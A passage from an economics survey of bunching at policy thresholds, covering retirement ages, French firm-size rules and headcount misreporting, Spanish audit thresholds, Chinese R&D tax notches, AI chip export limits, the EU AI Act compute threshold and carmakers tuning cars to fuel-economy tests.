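Two reforms suggest that the official retirement ages themselves attract people. When the government raised the full retirement age for women by one month for each month of birth, the bunching moved with it. When the pension fund began sending workers information letters much more often, more people retired at the normal age, which the letters used as their reference point. The information brought people closer to this threshold even though their financial incentive was to keep working.

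Self-employed people and workers in firms too small to be covered by employment protection rules also bunched strongly, which is evidence against employers being behind the pattern. Seibold could not rule out that some people retire at the earliest age because they have no savings to live on before then. He found no sign that those who understand money least follow the official age most, as one would expect if people were treating it as advice.

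He therefore argues that the normal retirement age works as a reference point, a value against which people judge gains and losses. In his model, work becomes more unpleasant past that age, which discourages people from working as much as a tax increase of at least 51 percentage points would. A fixed bonus for retiring at exactly that age would also create a spike, but it would leave gaps on both sides by drawing people from the months before and after, and there are no such gaps in the data.

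Taxpayers may have reference points too. In *Quantifying Loss-Averse Tax Manipulation*, Rees-Jones (2017) studied US returns around the point where a refund turns into a bill. A dollar saved is worth the same on either side of that point, but people who expect to owe money try harder to reduce their tax. He attributes this to loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain.

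We can still describe all these people as maximizing something, as Seibold does when he adds a dislike of working past the normal age to the model, but then bunching no longer shows what they are maximizing. An agent that reaches a cap stops because it can go no further, even though its objective is still rising. A German worker who stops working at 65 could continue and would be paid more for it. Bunching shows that the threshold matters to people, but we need other evidence to tell whether they are pursuing money, such as bunching that grows with the size of the financial incentive or disappears when the incentive does.

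In Seibold's simulations, raising the normal retirement age from 65 to 66 made people retire three months later on average and improved the public finances by €1.1 billion a year. The government would have to almost double the existing financial reward for working longer to get the same delay, at a net cost of €1.0 billion a year.

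## Firms at size, revenue and notification thresholds

Many German workers retired at 65 even though they would have gained by waiting. Firms have a clearer reason to stay on the favourable side of a threshold, because crossing it usually costs them money. They also report most of the data that show which side they are on. A firm can stay under a limit of 50 employees by hiring fewer people or by reporting fewer than it has, and a researcher who sees only the reports can't tell which it did.

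### French firms with 49 employees

A French firm that reached 50 employees had to set up a works council (an elected staff body with its own budget), form a health and safety committee and share part of its profits with its workers. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) used the tax returns of all French firms from 1995 to 2007, about 2.2 million a year. Far fewer firms reported 50 employees than 49. The paper found no bunching below 50 in the United States, where these rules did not apply.

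The counterfactual distribution for the French firms is a power law instead of a polynomial. In many countries the number of firms falls with size so regularly that it forms a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales. The French firms followed one such line until a bulge just below 50 employees. After a range of sizes with unusually few firms, they followed a lower line with about the same slope.

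To interpret this pattern, Garicano and colleagues used a model in which a manager of ability α who employs *n* workers at a wage *w* produces αn^θ. The exponent θ is below 1 because the manager's attention is limited, so each extra worker adds less than the one before. The manager's profit is

αn^θ − wn with up to 49 employees, and

αn^θ − τwn − F with 50 or more,

where τ raises the cost of every worker and *F* is a fixed charge. This is a notch like the one in the tax example.

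With θ set at 0.8, a value from earlier research, the model fitted manufacturing firms in 2000 best when the rules added 2.3% to the cost of each worker. Surprisingly, the estimated fixed charge was negative, at about 94% of one worker's annual wage. A firm with 50 employees therefore paid 50 × 0.023 − 0.94, or about a fifth of one worker's wage. Garicano and colleagues suggest that collecting the information the rules required may also have helped firms run more efficiently.

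The marginal manager was equally well off with 49 employees and with 59. In this model, a 2.3% rise in the cost of labour reduces a firm's best size by about 11%, so without the rules she would have employed about 66 people at the same wage. Firms that would have had between 49 and 66 employees therefore stop at 49, and larger firms shrink by 11%. This puts the second line about 9% below the first, and the researchers inferred the 2.3% from this drop. The estimate depends heavily on θ. The estimated cost per worker is 5.9% when θ is 0.5 and 0.7% when θ is 0.9.

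The total loss from the rules was an estimated 3.4% of GDP, mainly because French wages could not fall far enough to prevent unemployment. With fully flexible wages, the estimated loss would have been 1.3%.

### The same firms in the payroll records

French employers also send the social security system a declaration for every employee, which it uses to calculate pensions and other benefits. In *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*, Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022) used these declarations to recalculate each firm's headcount for 2002 to 2015, using the tax return's definition. The peak at 49 employees disappeared, and the distribution was smooth around 50.

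Firms were careless about their headcounts even well away from the threshold. Only 10% to 20% there declared exactly the number the researchers counted, although about half of the firms with 30 to 70 employees were within one employee of it. But the share that declared too few rose from about 50% to 70% as the true headcount approached 50.

The share of firms that left out exactly one employee also jumped among firms with 50, the share that left out exactly two jumped among firms with 51, and so on. In each case the missing employees brought the declared total to 49. Askenazy and colleagues still found smaller jumps among firms that would have to leave out more than 20 employees to reach 49.

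Another possible explanation is that the declared numbers were right and noise in the payroll count scattered a real cluster of firms at 49 over the neighbouring sizes. But noise should lower the count as often as it raises it, so there should have been a spike of firms declaring 49 among those with a payroll count of 48. Askenazy and colleagues found no such spike.

Garicano and colleagues had considered misreporting and doubted that it mattered much. They pointed to heavy fines and prison sentences, the 2,190 officials who monitored firms in 2009, and the difficulty of hiding a worker who has a contract, health insurance and a pension. But the firms in the payroll records declared every worker to social security and then put a false total on their tax returns, where the tax office generally did not use the number to calculate anything. France's statistical office considered the figure so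 unreliable that from 2008 it used other sources instead wherever it could.

Garicano and colleagues also found signs that firms had changed how they operated. Just below the threshold, investment per worker was unusually high, and annual hours per worker rose from about 1,650 to 1,710, as if firms were using machines and overtime instead of hiring. An understated headcount could produce the same pattern, because dividing by too few workers raises both figures. Misreporting could also explain why 12% of the firms that declared 49 employees declared the same number the next year, compared with 4% of those that declared 47. Askenazy and colleagues found that firms just below 50 were two to three times as likely as others to declare an unchanged headcount, but they found no such pattern in the payroll counts.

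The two teams still disagree about the larger firms. Garicano and colleagues had checked the social security records and found a less distinct jump at 50 but similar cost estimates, because these depend mainly on the drop between the two lines and much less on the spike. The official full-time-equivalent figures they used left out almost a quarter of jobs, most of them short or badly paid. Askenazy and colleagues put most of these jobs back and found no break at 50. I would trust their count more on whether there is a spike, since they built it to match the definition on the tax return. The case against any real effect on size is weaker, because even in the payroll counts, headcounts just below the threshold varied slightly less from year to year than those just above it, which suggests that a few firms did avoid growing past it.

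### Why a false number was enough

The labour rules didn't use the declared headcount. A firm had to hold works council elections if it had reached 50 full-time equivalents, with a half-time worker counted as half, in at least 12 months of the past three years. A firm could have avoided this duty by reaching 50 in no more than 11 of those months. Askenazy and colleagues looked for bunching at 11 months and found none.

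Firms' behavior followed the headcount they had declared. The share of firms that had a works council, or had at least organized an election for one, rose from about 25% to 60% when the declared headcount reached 50, but didn't jump when the full-time-equivalent count reached 50. More than half of the firms with about 70 full-time equivalents had not sent the authorities an election report. Profit-sharing showed the same pattern.

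Askenazy and colleagues think the reason is that other people could see only the declared headcount. Commercial registries published it, so a trade union could look it up. To calculate the legal count, the union would have needed the hours in every part-time contract, and only an auditor appointed by the works council could see all of those. Workers without a council therefore could not prove that they were entitled to one. Labour inspectors could ask for the data, but the researchers found no sign in thousands of pages of the inspectorate's annual reports that inspectors checked firm size.

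Enforcement could take years. In one dispute, a firm refused to share its profits for 2005 on the grounds that it had fewer than 50 employees. After the firm grew and acquired a works council, the council appointed an auditor, who put the count for three months at 50.31, 50.00 and 50.14. The employer's auditor put it at 49.98, 49.67 and 49.33. Workers went to court in 2009, and France's highest civil court ruled in their favour in 2017.

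Firms probably saved money by declaring fewer than 50 employees. Those that declared 40 to 49 made about €6,400 of profit per employee, and those that declared 50 or more made about €5,300. For a firm of 50, the difference is about €55,000 a year, and Askenazy and colleagues estimate that works councils and profit-sharing account for about €40,000 of it. These figures compare different firms, and a firm that expects to share its profits may also arrange to report less profit.

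They also followed firms with 50 to 54 employees on the payroll, comparing those that declared fewer than 50 with those that did not. The firms that understated their size had grown much faster beforehand, and many were reaching the threshold for the first time. Afterwards the two groups grew at similar rates. Because their histories differed so much, this does not prove that the threshold had no effect on growth, but the firms that understated their size do not appear to have stopped hiring.

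### One firm on paper, two in practice

Firms can also stay below a size limit by splitting in two, much as a buyer in Jerusalem might buy two adjoining apartments and knock down the wall between them. Each half really is below the limit, so checking its headcount or sales would reveal nothing wrong.

Value-added tax gives small firms a reason to split into several entities, because a firm with sales below a threshold does not have to register. Onji (2009) found evidence that Japanese firms posed as several smaller ones to avoid compulsory registration. Spain's tax agency has also documented firms dividing their activity between legal entities.

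Garicano and colleagues tested whether French firms stayed below 50 employees by splitting, for example into two firms of 25 under one owner. Independent firms, which had no sister company to hold the extra employees, showed the same break at 50. Among subsidiaries of larger groups, the break was smaller when the researchers added up each group's employees than when they counted each subsidiary separately, which could mean that some groups had spread their staff across several companies. But if many firms were dividing in two, an unusual number of new firms should have appeared with 45 to 49 employees, and that did not happen.

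An owner who splits a firm has to file separate accounts, show that the two firms operate independently and accept less control over them. An employer who can falsely report 49 employees without consequences has little reason to split the firm.

### Hiding from the tax inspectors in Spain

The French threshold gave firms new duties, while the Spanish threshold studied in *Under the Radar* (Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez, 2015) changed only how closely the tax authority monitored them. Since 1995 a special unit has monitored firms that report more than €6 million of annual revenue. Firms on both sides of the threshold pay the same tax rates, file the same forms and go through the same automatic checks, but the unit has more auditors per firm, and more experienced ones. The study used the accounts of about 285,000 firms with revenues between €3 million and €9 million from 1995 to 2007.

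They found clear bunching just below €6 million, though it was more spread out than a single spike, perhaps because a firm has to report or hide a large sale as a whole. They estimated the counterfactual distribution with the polynomial method, leaving out revenues from €5.7 million to about €6.5 million, and set the upper limit where the missing mass matched the excess mass. Firms in the affected range reported on average €94,000 less revenue than they would have without the threshold, or about 1.6% of their revenue.

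Many firms did not react. Between €6 million and €6.1 million, there were still about two thirds as many firms as expected without the threshold. Correcting for the firms that did not react, as Kleven and Waseem did in Pakistan, raises the average response to €276,000 among those that did. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez treat this as a lower bound and €520,000 as an upper bound. The lower bound is less certain than the uncorrected average because they had to choose how far above €6 million to look for firms that had not reacted.

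Some of these firms might really have sold less. To find out, Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez worked out how each kind of response would affect the other figures in a firm's accounts. If productive firms cut their output to get below the threshold, the ratios of materials and labour to sales would fall just below €6 million and jump up just above it, because productive firms need less of both for each euro of sales. If firms only hid revenue, they would report the same inputs with smaller sales, so both ratios would be too high just below the threshold and drop above it. A firm evading several taxes at once would also overstate its materials, which reduces its profits tax and value-added tax, and understate its wages, which reduces its payroll tax.

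| Response | Materials as a share of revenue, on crossing €6 million | Wages as a share of revenue, on crossing €6 million |
|---|---|---|
| Producing less | rise | rise |
| Hiding revenue only | fall | fall |
| Hiding revenue, overstating materials and understating wages | fall | rise |
| What the accounts contained | fall from almost 80% to 78% | rise from 10% to 11% |

Only the third kind of response fits both changes. The other possibility is that firms with many employees find it harder to cheat and so seldom bunch, which would leave firms with low wage bills below the threshold. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez reject this because sectors with larger workforces did not bunch less, though the test is fairly rough because it compares only 16 sectors. Taxable profit was also about 5% of revenue below the threshold and 6% above it. This gap is harder to explain by who bunches, because it persisted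 among firms too far from €6 million to have moved because of the threshold.

Firms that sold mainly to other businesses responded most. In metal manufacturing, transport and specialized construction, where less than a tenth of sales went to final consumers, the average reduction in reported revenue was €110,000 to €150,000. Among retailers, restaurants and hotels it was €60,000 to €70,000. Business customers record their purchases to claim them against tax, so an auditor can check the seller's records against the buyer's, which isn't possible when a diner pays in cash. Restaurants may well hide more of their income than metal manufacturers, but extra auditors are less of a threat to them, so they have less reason to stay below €6 million.

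The same firms did not respond to a threshold that directly affected their tax bill. Spain taxed profits at a rate five percentage points lower for companies below a revenue limit, which rose over the years from €1.5 million to €8 million. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez found no bunching at any of these limits, even among firms with taxable profits. They conclude that many firms thought the unit's attention could be very costly. The published version (Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez 2018) kept the central finding that firms bunch to avoid stricter enforcement.

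### Turning other costs into research

Some thresholds reward firms for reaching them, as the Gas Guzzler Tax rewards carmakers. China taxes the profits of certified high-tech companies at 15% instead of the 25% that has applied to other firms since 2008, provided they spend enough on research and development. The minimum is 6% of sales for companies with sales below 50 million yuan, 4% for those between 50 and 200 million, and 3% for larger ones. Before 2008 it was 5% for all of them.

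A company with sales of 300 million yuan and profits of 15 million might spend 8.9 million on research, just under 3% of its sales. If it spends another 100,000 yuan and gains the certificate, its tax bill falls by about 1.5 million.

*Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) uses the tax records of about 300,000 manufacturers a year from 2008 to 2011. Small firms bunched only at 6%, medium-sized ones only at 4% and large ones only at 3%. Large foreign-owned firms had their own low tax rates until the 2008 reform, and started bunching, at 3%, only after it. So they were responding to the tax incentive, and 3% was not simply a popular amount to spend on R&D.

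The threshold raised reported research spending in 2011 by an estimated 25% among large firms within reach of it, 17% among medium-sized ones and 10% among small ones. About half of the large firms that could have moved up to the threshold, and about 80% of the small ones, stayed below it. To get the lower tax rate, a firm also needed enough graduates on its staff, enough sales of high-tech products and an audit, and for some firms this cost more than the lower rate was worth.

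Chen and colleagues checked whether the extra research was real by looking at firms' other administrative expenses. Chinese accounting counts research as an administrative expense, along with items such as managers' salaries, travel and office equipment. If a firm reports part of its travel budget as research, its research figure goes up and its other administrative expenses go down by the same amount. These other expenses dropped suddenly at each threshold, by 0.8% of sales for large firms (about a quarter of the research they needed to report), 1.3% for medium-sized firms and 1.4% for small ones. There was no drop at the thresholds for other size groups.

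A firm could also have reached the threshold by understating its sales, but reported sales did not fall there. Chen and colleagues say this is because customers' invoices would reveal the missing sales, and because managers may not want to report low sales when their superiors judge them by that figure. They also found no sign that firms had reclassified expenses outside the administrative category.

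The drops do not measure exactly how much each firm relabelled, because the firms that chose to join the programme differed from those that did not. Chen and colleagues therefore fitted a model in which each firm chooses how much to spend on real research and how much to relabel. They estimated that 24.2% of reported research spending was relabelled.

Relabelling's share of the increase in reported research could be much larger than 24.2%, which is its share of all reported research. For a large firm at the 3% threshold, 24.2% of reported research is about 0.7% of sales. Relabelling would then account for about 70% of the increase if the firm would otherwise have spent 2% of its sales on research, but only about a third if it would otherwise have spent 1%. The model's figure also assumes that the missing administrative expenses were relabelled. Some firms may really have moved money from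 administration to research, or may have begun to record research that they had previously overlooked.

Garicano's team and Chen's studied opposite kinds of threshold, and the scope for false reporting mattered in both cases. Chen and colleagues argue that this scope can make a threshold a better design than an ordinary tax credit. A credit pays every firm for every yuan of research, so inspectors have to divide their effort among all of them, whereas a threshold lets them concentrate on the firms that claim to have crossed it. In their simulations, the threshold could produce more real research per yuan of lost tax if firms could easily relabel other spending as research, but the credit did better if relabelling was hard.

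When no second set of figures exists, a researcher can still ask whether firms could plausibly have changed their real activity enough to explain the bunching. Best, Brockmeyer and colleagues (2015) did this in *Production versus Revenue Efficiency with Limited Tax Capacity* for the Pakistani companies at the turnover-tax kink, most of which had probably overstated their costs. Many developing countries impose minimum taxes of this kind because turnover is harder to hide than profit, although taxing it distorts production.

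### Chips and training runs

AI chip makers have responded to thresholds by changing their products. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of chips that reached both a limit on computing performance and a limit on the speed at which they exchange data with other chips. Nvidia's A100 reached the second limit, 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia then offered Chinese customers the A800, a version of the A100 with the same computing performance but an exchange speed of 400 gigabytes per second.

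A year later the US government replaced the limit on exchange speed with limits on computing performance, which covered the A800. Nvidia then designed another chip, the H20. For a chip of its density, the controls began at a performance score of 2,400, and the H20 scored 2,368. Its computing performance was far below that of Nvidia's best chips, but it had more and faster memory than the H100, the leading chip at the time. Memory size and speed matter a lot for running AI models, and the performance score did not include them. In April 2025 the government required a licence for exports of the H20 too.

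Nvidia really did make its chips slower in the respects that the rules covered. Each new rule was followed by a product just outside it, which resembles Arbital's story of the nearest unblocked strategy. But the case involves one company and a few products, so there is no distribution in which to look for excess mass.

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose AI model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The developer then has to notify the European Commission, test the model for dangerous behaviour, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Because these duties all begin at once, the threshold is a notch.

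Outside estimates put the computation used to train GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at about twice the 10^25 threshold. The threshold has therefore not stopped the largest developers, who gain more from a bigger model than they lose by complying with the duties. Any bunching should come from developers that would otherwise have gone slightly past 10^25, such as smaller companies for which the paperwork is a heavier burden.

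Models just below a computation threshold would be harder to find than the French firms. Developers add up their own training computation, and there are no records like payrolls to check the total against. Outsiders usually have to infer it from the number of chips, how long they ran and how efficiently, and a 20% error in any of these could put a model on the wrong side of the threshold. Developers also have some choice over what to count, for instance when one model produces training data for another. As with the French headcount, a total just below the limit could mean a smaller training run or a different way of counting.

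## Carmakers and fuel-economy thresholds

Outsiders can check a car's fuel economy far more easily than the computation that went into an AI model. Carmakers must put their cars through a standard laboratory test, the US government publishes the results, and the tax that depends on them is also public. People who have worked in the industry can explain what engineers change to raise a rating. Researchers can therefore trace how carmakers respond to a threshold, from the rule to the changes in the car.

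### The tax and the test

The Gas Guzzler Tax took effect in 1980 and reached its full rates in 1991. At those rates, a carmaker pays nothing on a car rated at 22.5 miles per gallon or more and $1,000 on a car rated just below that. The tax rises by $300 to $1,300 each time the rating falls below another value ending in .5, until it reaches $7,700 for cars rated below 12.5. For example, the tax is $2,100 on any car rated from 18.5 to 19.4 and $2,600 on a car rated at 18.4.

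Pickups, sport-utility vehicles and vans are exempt from the US gas guzzler tax, so it falls mainly on fast, expensive cars that sell in small numbers. Sallee and Slemrod report that in 2008 the tax applied to 77 of the 1,248 combinations of engine and transmission on the market.

For the test, a driver takes the car through a city course and a highway course on a treadmill, and technicians work out from the exhaust how much fuel it burned. If *C* and *H* are the city and highway results in miles per gallon, the tax rating is

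1 / (0.55/C + 0.45/H).

A car that gets 16 miles per gallon in the city and 22.5 on the highway has a combined rating of 18.4. If both results rise by 0.1, the rating becomes 18.5 and the maker saves $500 in tax on every car it sells.

A carmaker chooses the engine, transmission and body shape years before the official test, when it knows the rating only roughly. A few months before production, it tests prototypes and finds out how close the car is to a threshold. Engineers can still fit lighter parts or different tyres, use low-friction lubricants, or reprogram the car to change gear at different speeds. They can also add a spoiler, or underbody panels that smooth the airflow. According to R&D World, Sallee and Slemrod say all of this is legal.

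Carmakers seldom talk about adjusting cars to meet fuel-economy thresholds, but former employees and government officials told Sallee and Slemrod that it happens. In 2009 Nissan said publicly that it would adjust some models to qualify for a US scheme that paid people to replace old cars. Repeating the test until a car does well is less useful, because US rules require the maker to report every valid result and average them.

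Many drivers attribute the "skip shift" to the tax. This feature forces a manual gearbox from first gear straight to fourth at certain speeds. Other companies sell kits that claim to disable it. A driver who installs one loses the fuel saving, but the car keeps its fuel-economy rating.

### The pile at .5

Sallee and Slemrod used the US tax authority's list of every car that owed the tax. Between 1991 and 2009, 150 models had fuel-economy ratings ending in .5 and 99 had ratings ending in .4. Without the tax, the two counts should have been about equal, and the probability of 150 or more out of 249 ending in .5 by chance is 0.0007. This probability hardly changed when they allowed for the overall shape of the distribution, using either a straight line or a fifth-degree polynomial.

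There were also more models than expected with ratings ending in .6. Sallee and Slemrod suggest that engineers have only a limited set of changes to choose from, each of which raises the rating by a fixed amount, so some cars overshoot the threshold. The South African taxpayers who could choose only from scattered incomes had the same difficulty.

If the 249 models had split evenly, about 125 would have ended in .4. Only about 25 of those seem to have moved, so roughly four fifths of the models that were a tenth of a mile per gallon short of a lower tax stayed there. A likely reason is that redesigning a part costs about the same however many cars the maker sells. A change that saves $500 a car, for example, would be worth $150,000 a year on a model that sells 300 cars and $5 million on one that sells 10,000. Models with higher sales were more likely to be on the favourable side, by about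 10 percentage points for each tenfold increase in sales. A lower tax can also raise sales by lowering the price, but Sallee and Slemrod argue that buyers would have to be extraordinarily sensitive to price for this to explain the difference.

The size of the tax saving mattered less than the notch model predicts. Taxed cars near a more valuable notch were no more likely to be on its favourable side, even after adjusting for sales. Makers of the least fuel-efficient cars face some of the largest notches, but their customers may not care about a few hundred dollars, or may even like a low fuel-economy rating.

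Bunching was greatest at 22.5 miles per gallon, where the gas guzzler tax disappears. From 1998 to 2007, 82% of the cars within one mile per gallon of that threshold were above it. A polynomial fitted to the rest of the distribution predicted 57%, so more than half of the cars that would have fallen just short ended up above the threshold instead. Crossing it saves $1,000 per car, more than crossing most of the other thresholds. It also means the car is no longer officially a gas guzzler, which Sallee and Slemrod think carmakers may value for its own sake.

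### Cars that did not owe the tax

An unknown quirk of engineering or of the test could also produce extra ratings at .5. To rule this out, Sallee and Slemrod ran placebo checks on vehicles whose makers had no reason to aim for .5. They calculated the tax ratings of 5,422 passenger cars rated above the taxed range and 3,236 light trucks rated inside it, and found no bunching in either group.

They also examined about 18,000 ratings that the government uses to check whether each company's fleet meets a minimum average. These come from the same tests, but the government does not round them to whole numbers before averaging, so reaching .5 gives a car no special advantage. Slightly more of them ended in .5 than in .4, but the difference was not statistically significant.

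The exemption for light trucks gave carmakers another way to avoid the tax. In 1985, when the tax first reached cars rated at 20 miles per gallon, the market share of cars rated between 20 and 22.5 fell steeply and the share of trucks with the same ratings jumped. In another paper, Sallee interpreted this as carmakers designing vehicles to count as trucks, which also made it easier to meet the fleet-average rule. The Chilean panel truck with windows and seats was the same kind of response. Redesigning cars as trucks doesn't add to the pile at .5, because the tax doesn't apply to trucks.

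### Rounding on the label

Every new car sold in the United States carries a label with its city and highway fuel economy in whole numbers. A car that gets 29.49 miles per gallon on the highway is labeled 29, and one that gets 29.50 is labeled 30. Sallee and Slemrod call this a presentation notch. Crossing the threshold doesn't change any tax or subsidy, so the carmaker gains only if buyers prefer the higher number. The label figures come from the same tests as the tax rating, but the government scales them down to reflect ordinary driving, so a car can be close to a threshold on one measure but not on the other.

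The data cover 1978 to 1983 and 1998 to 2007. Of the 1,424 models with highway figures ending in .4 or .5, 791 ended in .5, which rounds up, while 712 would have done so if the two endings were equally common. For city figures, 742 of 1,382 rounded up. Chrysler, Ford and General Motors bunched more than other companies, and 64% of their city figures near the threshold rounded up. They sold a larger share of their cars in the United States than foreign companies did, and the fleet-average rule had given them practice at fine adjustments.

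Sallee and Slemrod compared this bunching with the bunching at the tax thresholds to estimate how much a higher label number was worth. They put it at about $400 to $540 for the highway figure and $750 for the city figure. They calculated that the fuel a typical car would save was worth only $165 and $385, respectively. They warn that the estimates are very uncertain. One serious weakness is that the method assumes larger tax savings lead to more bunching, which was true in their data only when they included the threshold at 22.5.

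### Canada's surprise

Canada measures fuel economy in litres per 100 kilometres, so a lower number is better. In March 2007 the government introduced rebates of $1,000 to $2,000 for the most economical cars and taxes of $1,000 to $4,000 on the least economical. A car that used 5.5 litres qualified for a $2,000 rebate, while one that used 5.6 qualified for $1,500. The announcement came too late to affect the 2007 models. Carmakers had about half a year before most 2008 models went into production, which was long enough to make small adjustments but not to design a new engine.

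Sallee and Slemrod matched 812 models from 2007 with their 2008 versions. Most stayed in the same bracket, but 41 moved to a better one and 5 to a worse one. That could be ordinary progress in fuel economy, so they looked at the 71 models that had been within 0.3 litres of a better bracket in 2007. Fifteen kept the same rating. Of the 56 whose ratings changed, 26 ended up just over the threshold and only 3 just short of it.

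Models within 0.3 litres of a better bracket were also more likely than the others to improve by at least that much (28% compared with 13.5%). There was no clear difference for models within 0.1 litres, perhaps because many cars improve by 0.1 litres from one year to the next anyway.

### What the last tenth costs

The tax on cars with low fuel economy is meant to encourage carmakers to improve them, so fitting better tyres to reach 18.5 miles per gallon has some benefit. Sallee and Slemrod asked whether that benefit justifies the cost. The tax averages about $800 per mile per gallon, and they assume that one more mile per gallon is worth the same amount to society. A smooth tax would save a carmaker $80 for each tenth of a mile per gallon. With notches, the carmaker saves about $800 for the tenth that crosses a threshold and nothing for the others. It would therefore spend up to $800 to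 raise a car from 18.4 to 18.5, an improvement worth $80 to the public, but nothing to raise a car from 18.5 to 18.6.

The cars that moved across a threshold improved by one or two tenths of a mile per gallon, and the reward averaged $4,766 per mile per gallon. If the costs of the changes are spread evenly between zero and the reward, carmakers spent half the reward on average, or about $2,380 per mile per gallon, on improvements worth $800. Averaged over all taxed cars, the improvement was about 0.0066 miles per gallon, so the loss comes to $10.50 a car. A smooth tax would have produced a gain of $2.70 a car, because carmakers would have made only the changes worth making.

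This loss would become a gain only if an extra mile per gallon were worth more than about $2,380 to society, about three times the assumed $800. Over the 162,500 miles that Sallee and Slemrod assume a car travels, going from 20 to 21 miles per gallon saves about 390 gallons, so burning each gallon would have to cause more than $6 of damage. Their calculation doesn't count the advantages of a simple schedule that buyers can easily understand. It also covers only the late adjustments, not any effect of the tax on the choice of engine or body. In their 2012 article, Sallee and Slemrod conclude that notches are an inefficient substitute for smooth policies.

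### Adding weight to get an easier target

The American and Canadian carmakers crossed their thresholds by improving fuel economy, even if only slightly. Japan's rules let carmakers benefit from making cars heavier, which makes them burn more fuel. The government sets each car a fuel-economy target that falls in steps as the car gets heavier. Under the standard that applied from 2001 to 2008, a car weighing 1,510 kilograms had a target of 13 kilometres per litre, and one weighing 1,520 had a target of 10.5. A company had to meet its targets on average across all the cars it sold, so adding ten kilograms to one model could make the rule easier for the whole company to satisfy.

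Large cars are harder to make fuel-efficient than small ones, so legislators based the targets on weight to avoid the very unequal costs that a single target would impose. But weight-based targets also give carmakers a reason to change the weight of their cars.

Ito and Sallee (2014), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, plotted the weights of car models sold in Japan from 2001 to 2013. Until 2008, there were more than twice as many models at each step in the fuel-economy standard as at neighbouring weights. When the government introduced a new standard in 2009 with steps at different weights, the spikes moved to the new steps. Under the old standard, there were 3.75 times as many models at 1,520 kilograms as the polynomial method predicted, and 8.5 times as many at 2,020 kilograms. The spikes were only 10 kilograms wide, so carmakers could evidently control weight very precisely.

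Ito and Sallee (2018) estimate that carmakers made about 10% of models heavier in response to the rule, by an average of 110 kilograms. High (2018) reports the same figures in *Size-based standards incentivize automakers to increase size of cars, study finds*.

The 110-kilogram estimate is less certain than the 10% estimate because nobody can observe how much the models at a step would otherwise have weighed. Ito and Sallee assume that they all came from the weight class just below, so the estimated increase depends partly on the width of that class. Most classes under the old standard were 250 kilograms wide, and the estimated increases at most steps were between 100 and 150 kilograms. When most classes narrowed to 110 or 120 kilograms under the new standard, the estimates at most steps fell to between 50 and 70. Ito and Sallee regard their figures as lower bounds, since some cars may have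 moved up by more than one class.

They also estimated how many deaths the extra weight would cause. Heavier cars protect the people inside them but are more dangerous to everyone else on the road. Using another study's estimate of that danger and a value of $9.3 million per life, they calculated a cost of $2,026 for each car that had gained 110 kilograms. If this applied to 10% of the 5 million new cars sold in Japan each year, the annual total would be $1.0 billion, or roughly 100 extra deaths over the lifetime of each year's cars.

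Ito and Sallee estimated the cost at $686 million in an earlier draft, so this is only a rough figure. It also assumes that the share of cars sold that gained weight matches the share of models that did, although popular models may have gained weight more or less often than others. If the average increase was 60 kilograms instead of 110, the same calculation would give about $550 million. None of these figures includes the cost of the extra fuel.

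A subsidy that began in 2009 also shows the effect of the steps. It paid buyers $1,000 if their car met the new target for its weight. Between 2008 and 2012, most ordinary cars that came to qualify became both heavier and more economical. Kei-cars, Japan's smallest class, had nearly the same target at every weight, so adding weight did little to help them qualify. Most kei-cars that came to qualify improved their fuel economy and became slightly lighter. Kei-car buyers may care more about fuel than other buyers do, so the steps may not explain the whole difference.

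The weight rule was still cheaper than a single target that every company had to meet on its own. But according to High, it cost twice as much as a single target with trading, where companies that beat the target sell credits to companies that miss it.

Adding weight resembles the nearest unblocked strategy, except that the Japanese government had written the easier targets into the rule, so carmakers didn't need to search for a gap. The case is also unusual because the substitute behaviour is visible as bunching. The targets changed in steps with weight, the attribute that carmakers changed to avoid improving fuel economy, so researchers could count the cars that had gained weight.

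Since 2012, the fleet-average target in the United States has depended on a car's footprint, the area between its four tyres. The target falls smoothly as the footprint grows, so carmakers have a reason to make every car a little larger but no reason to stop at a particular size. A histogram of American car sizes would therefore have no spikes even if the rule had made every car larger.

### Cars tuned to the test

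The European Union announced a limit on the average carbon emissions of new cars in 2007, adopted it in 2009 and phased it in from 2012 to 2015. Several member states also began to base car taxes on emissions. The EU limit varied smoothly with weight, so it again had no thresholds where cars could bunch. If carmakers had not changed their cars, they would have owed an average fine of €1,250 per car. Emissions ratings came from a laboratory test of fuel consumption, and carmakers could lower a car's result without making it use less fuel on the road.

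According to industry and press accounts, the rules for preparing a test car were loose. Carmakers removed optional equipment and side mirrors, taped over the seams in the bodywork and overinflated the tyres. They could also calibrate an engine to run well at the speeds and accelerations in the test. The testing companies depended on carmakers for income. US rules were much more explicit about the test car and the procedure.

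*Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?* (Reynaert and Sallee, 2019) compares cars' official fuel-consumption ratings with their consumption on the road. The data came from a Dutch fuel-card company. Drivers entered their odometer reading each time they filled up, so the researchers could calculate actual consumption. After removing unreliable entries, they had 24 million fill-ups by 266,000 drivers.

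Cars released in the late 1990s used about 12% more fuel on the road than in official tests, and 2014 models used almost 55% more. Official consumption fell from about 6.2 litres per 100 kilometres for 2006 models to less than 4 for 2014 models, but on-road consumption fell only from about 6.5 litres for 2008 models to 5.9 for 2014 models. Reynaert and Sallee estimate that about 65% of the measured improvement since the policy began was false.

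Traffic, fuel prices and driving habits also changed over these years, but cars of different ages were on the road in the same month, so the researchers could compare new and old models under the same conditions. The gap still grew by about 41 percentage points from the oldest models to those of 2014, or by 34 points after adjusting for the car's age. It grew for all ten brands with the most data. Most of the drivers had company cars and did not pay for their own fuel, so they may have driven less economically than other people. That would affect the size of the gap in any one year, but it would explain the growth only if their driving had become steadily less economical relative to everyone else's.

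These data can't separate deliberate tricks from technologies that happen to work better in the test than on the road. Either way, a lower rating satisfied the rule, so carmakers had little reason to prefer improvements that also worked outside the laboratory. Volkswagen went further and broke the law. In 2015 it admitted that software in its diesel cars detected emissions tests and turned on the full pollution controls only during them.

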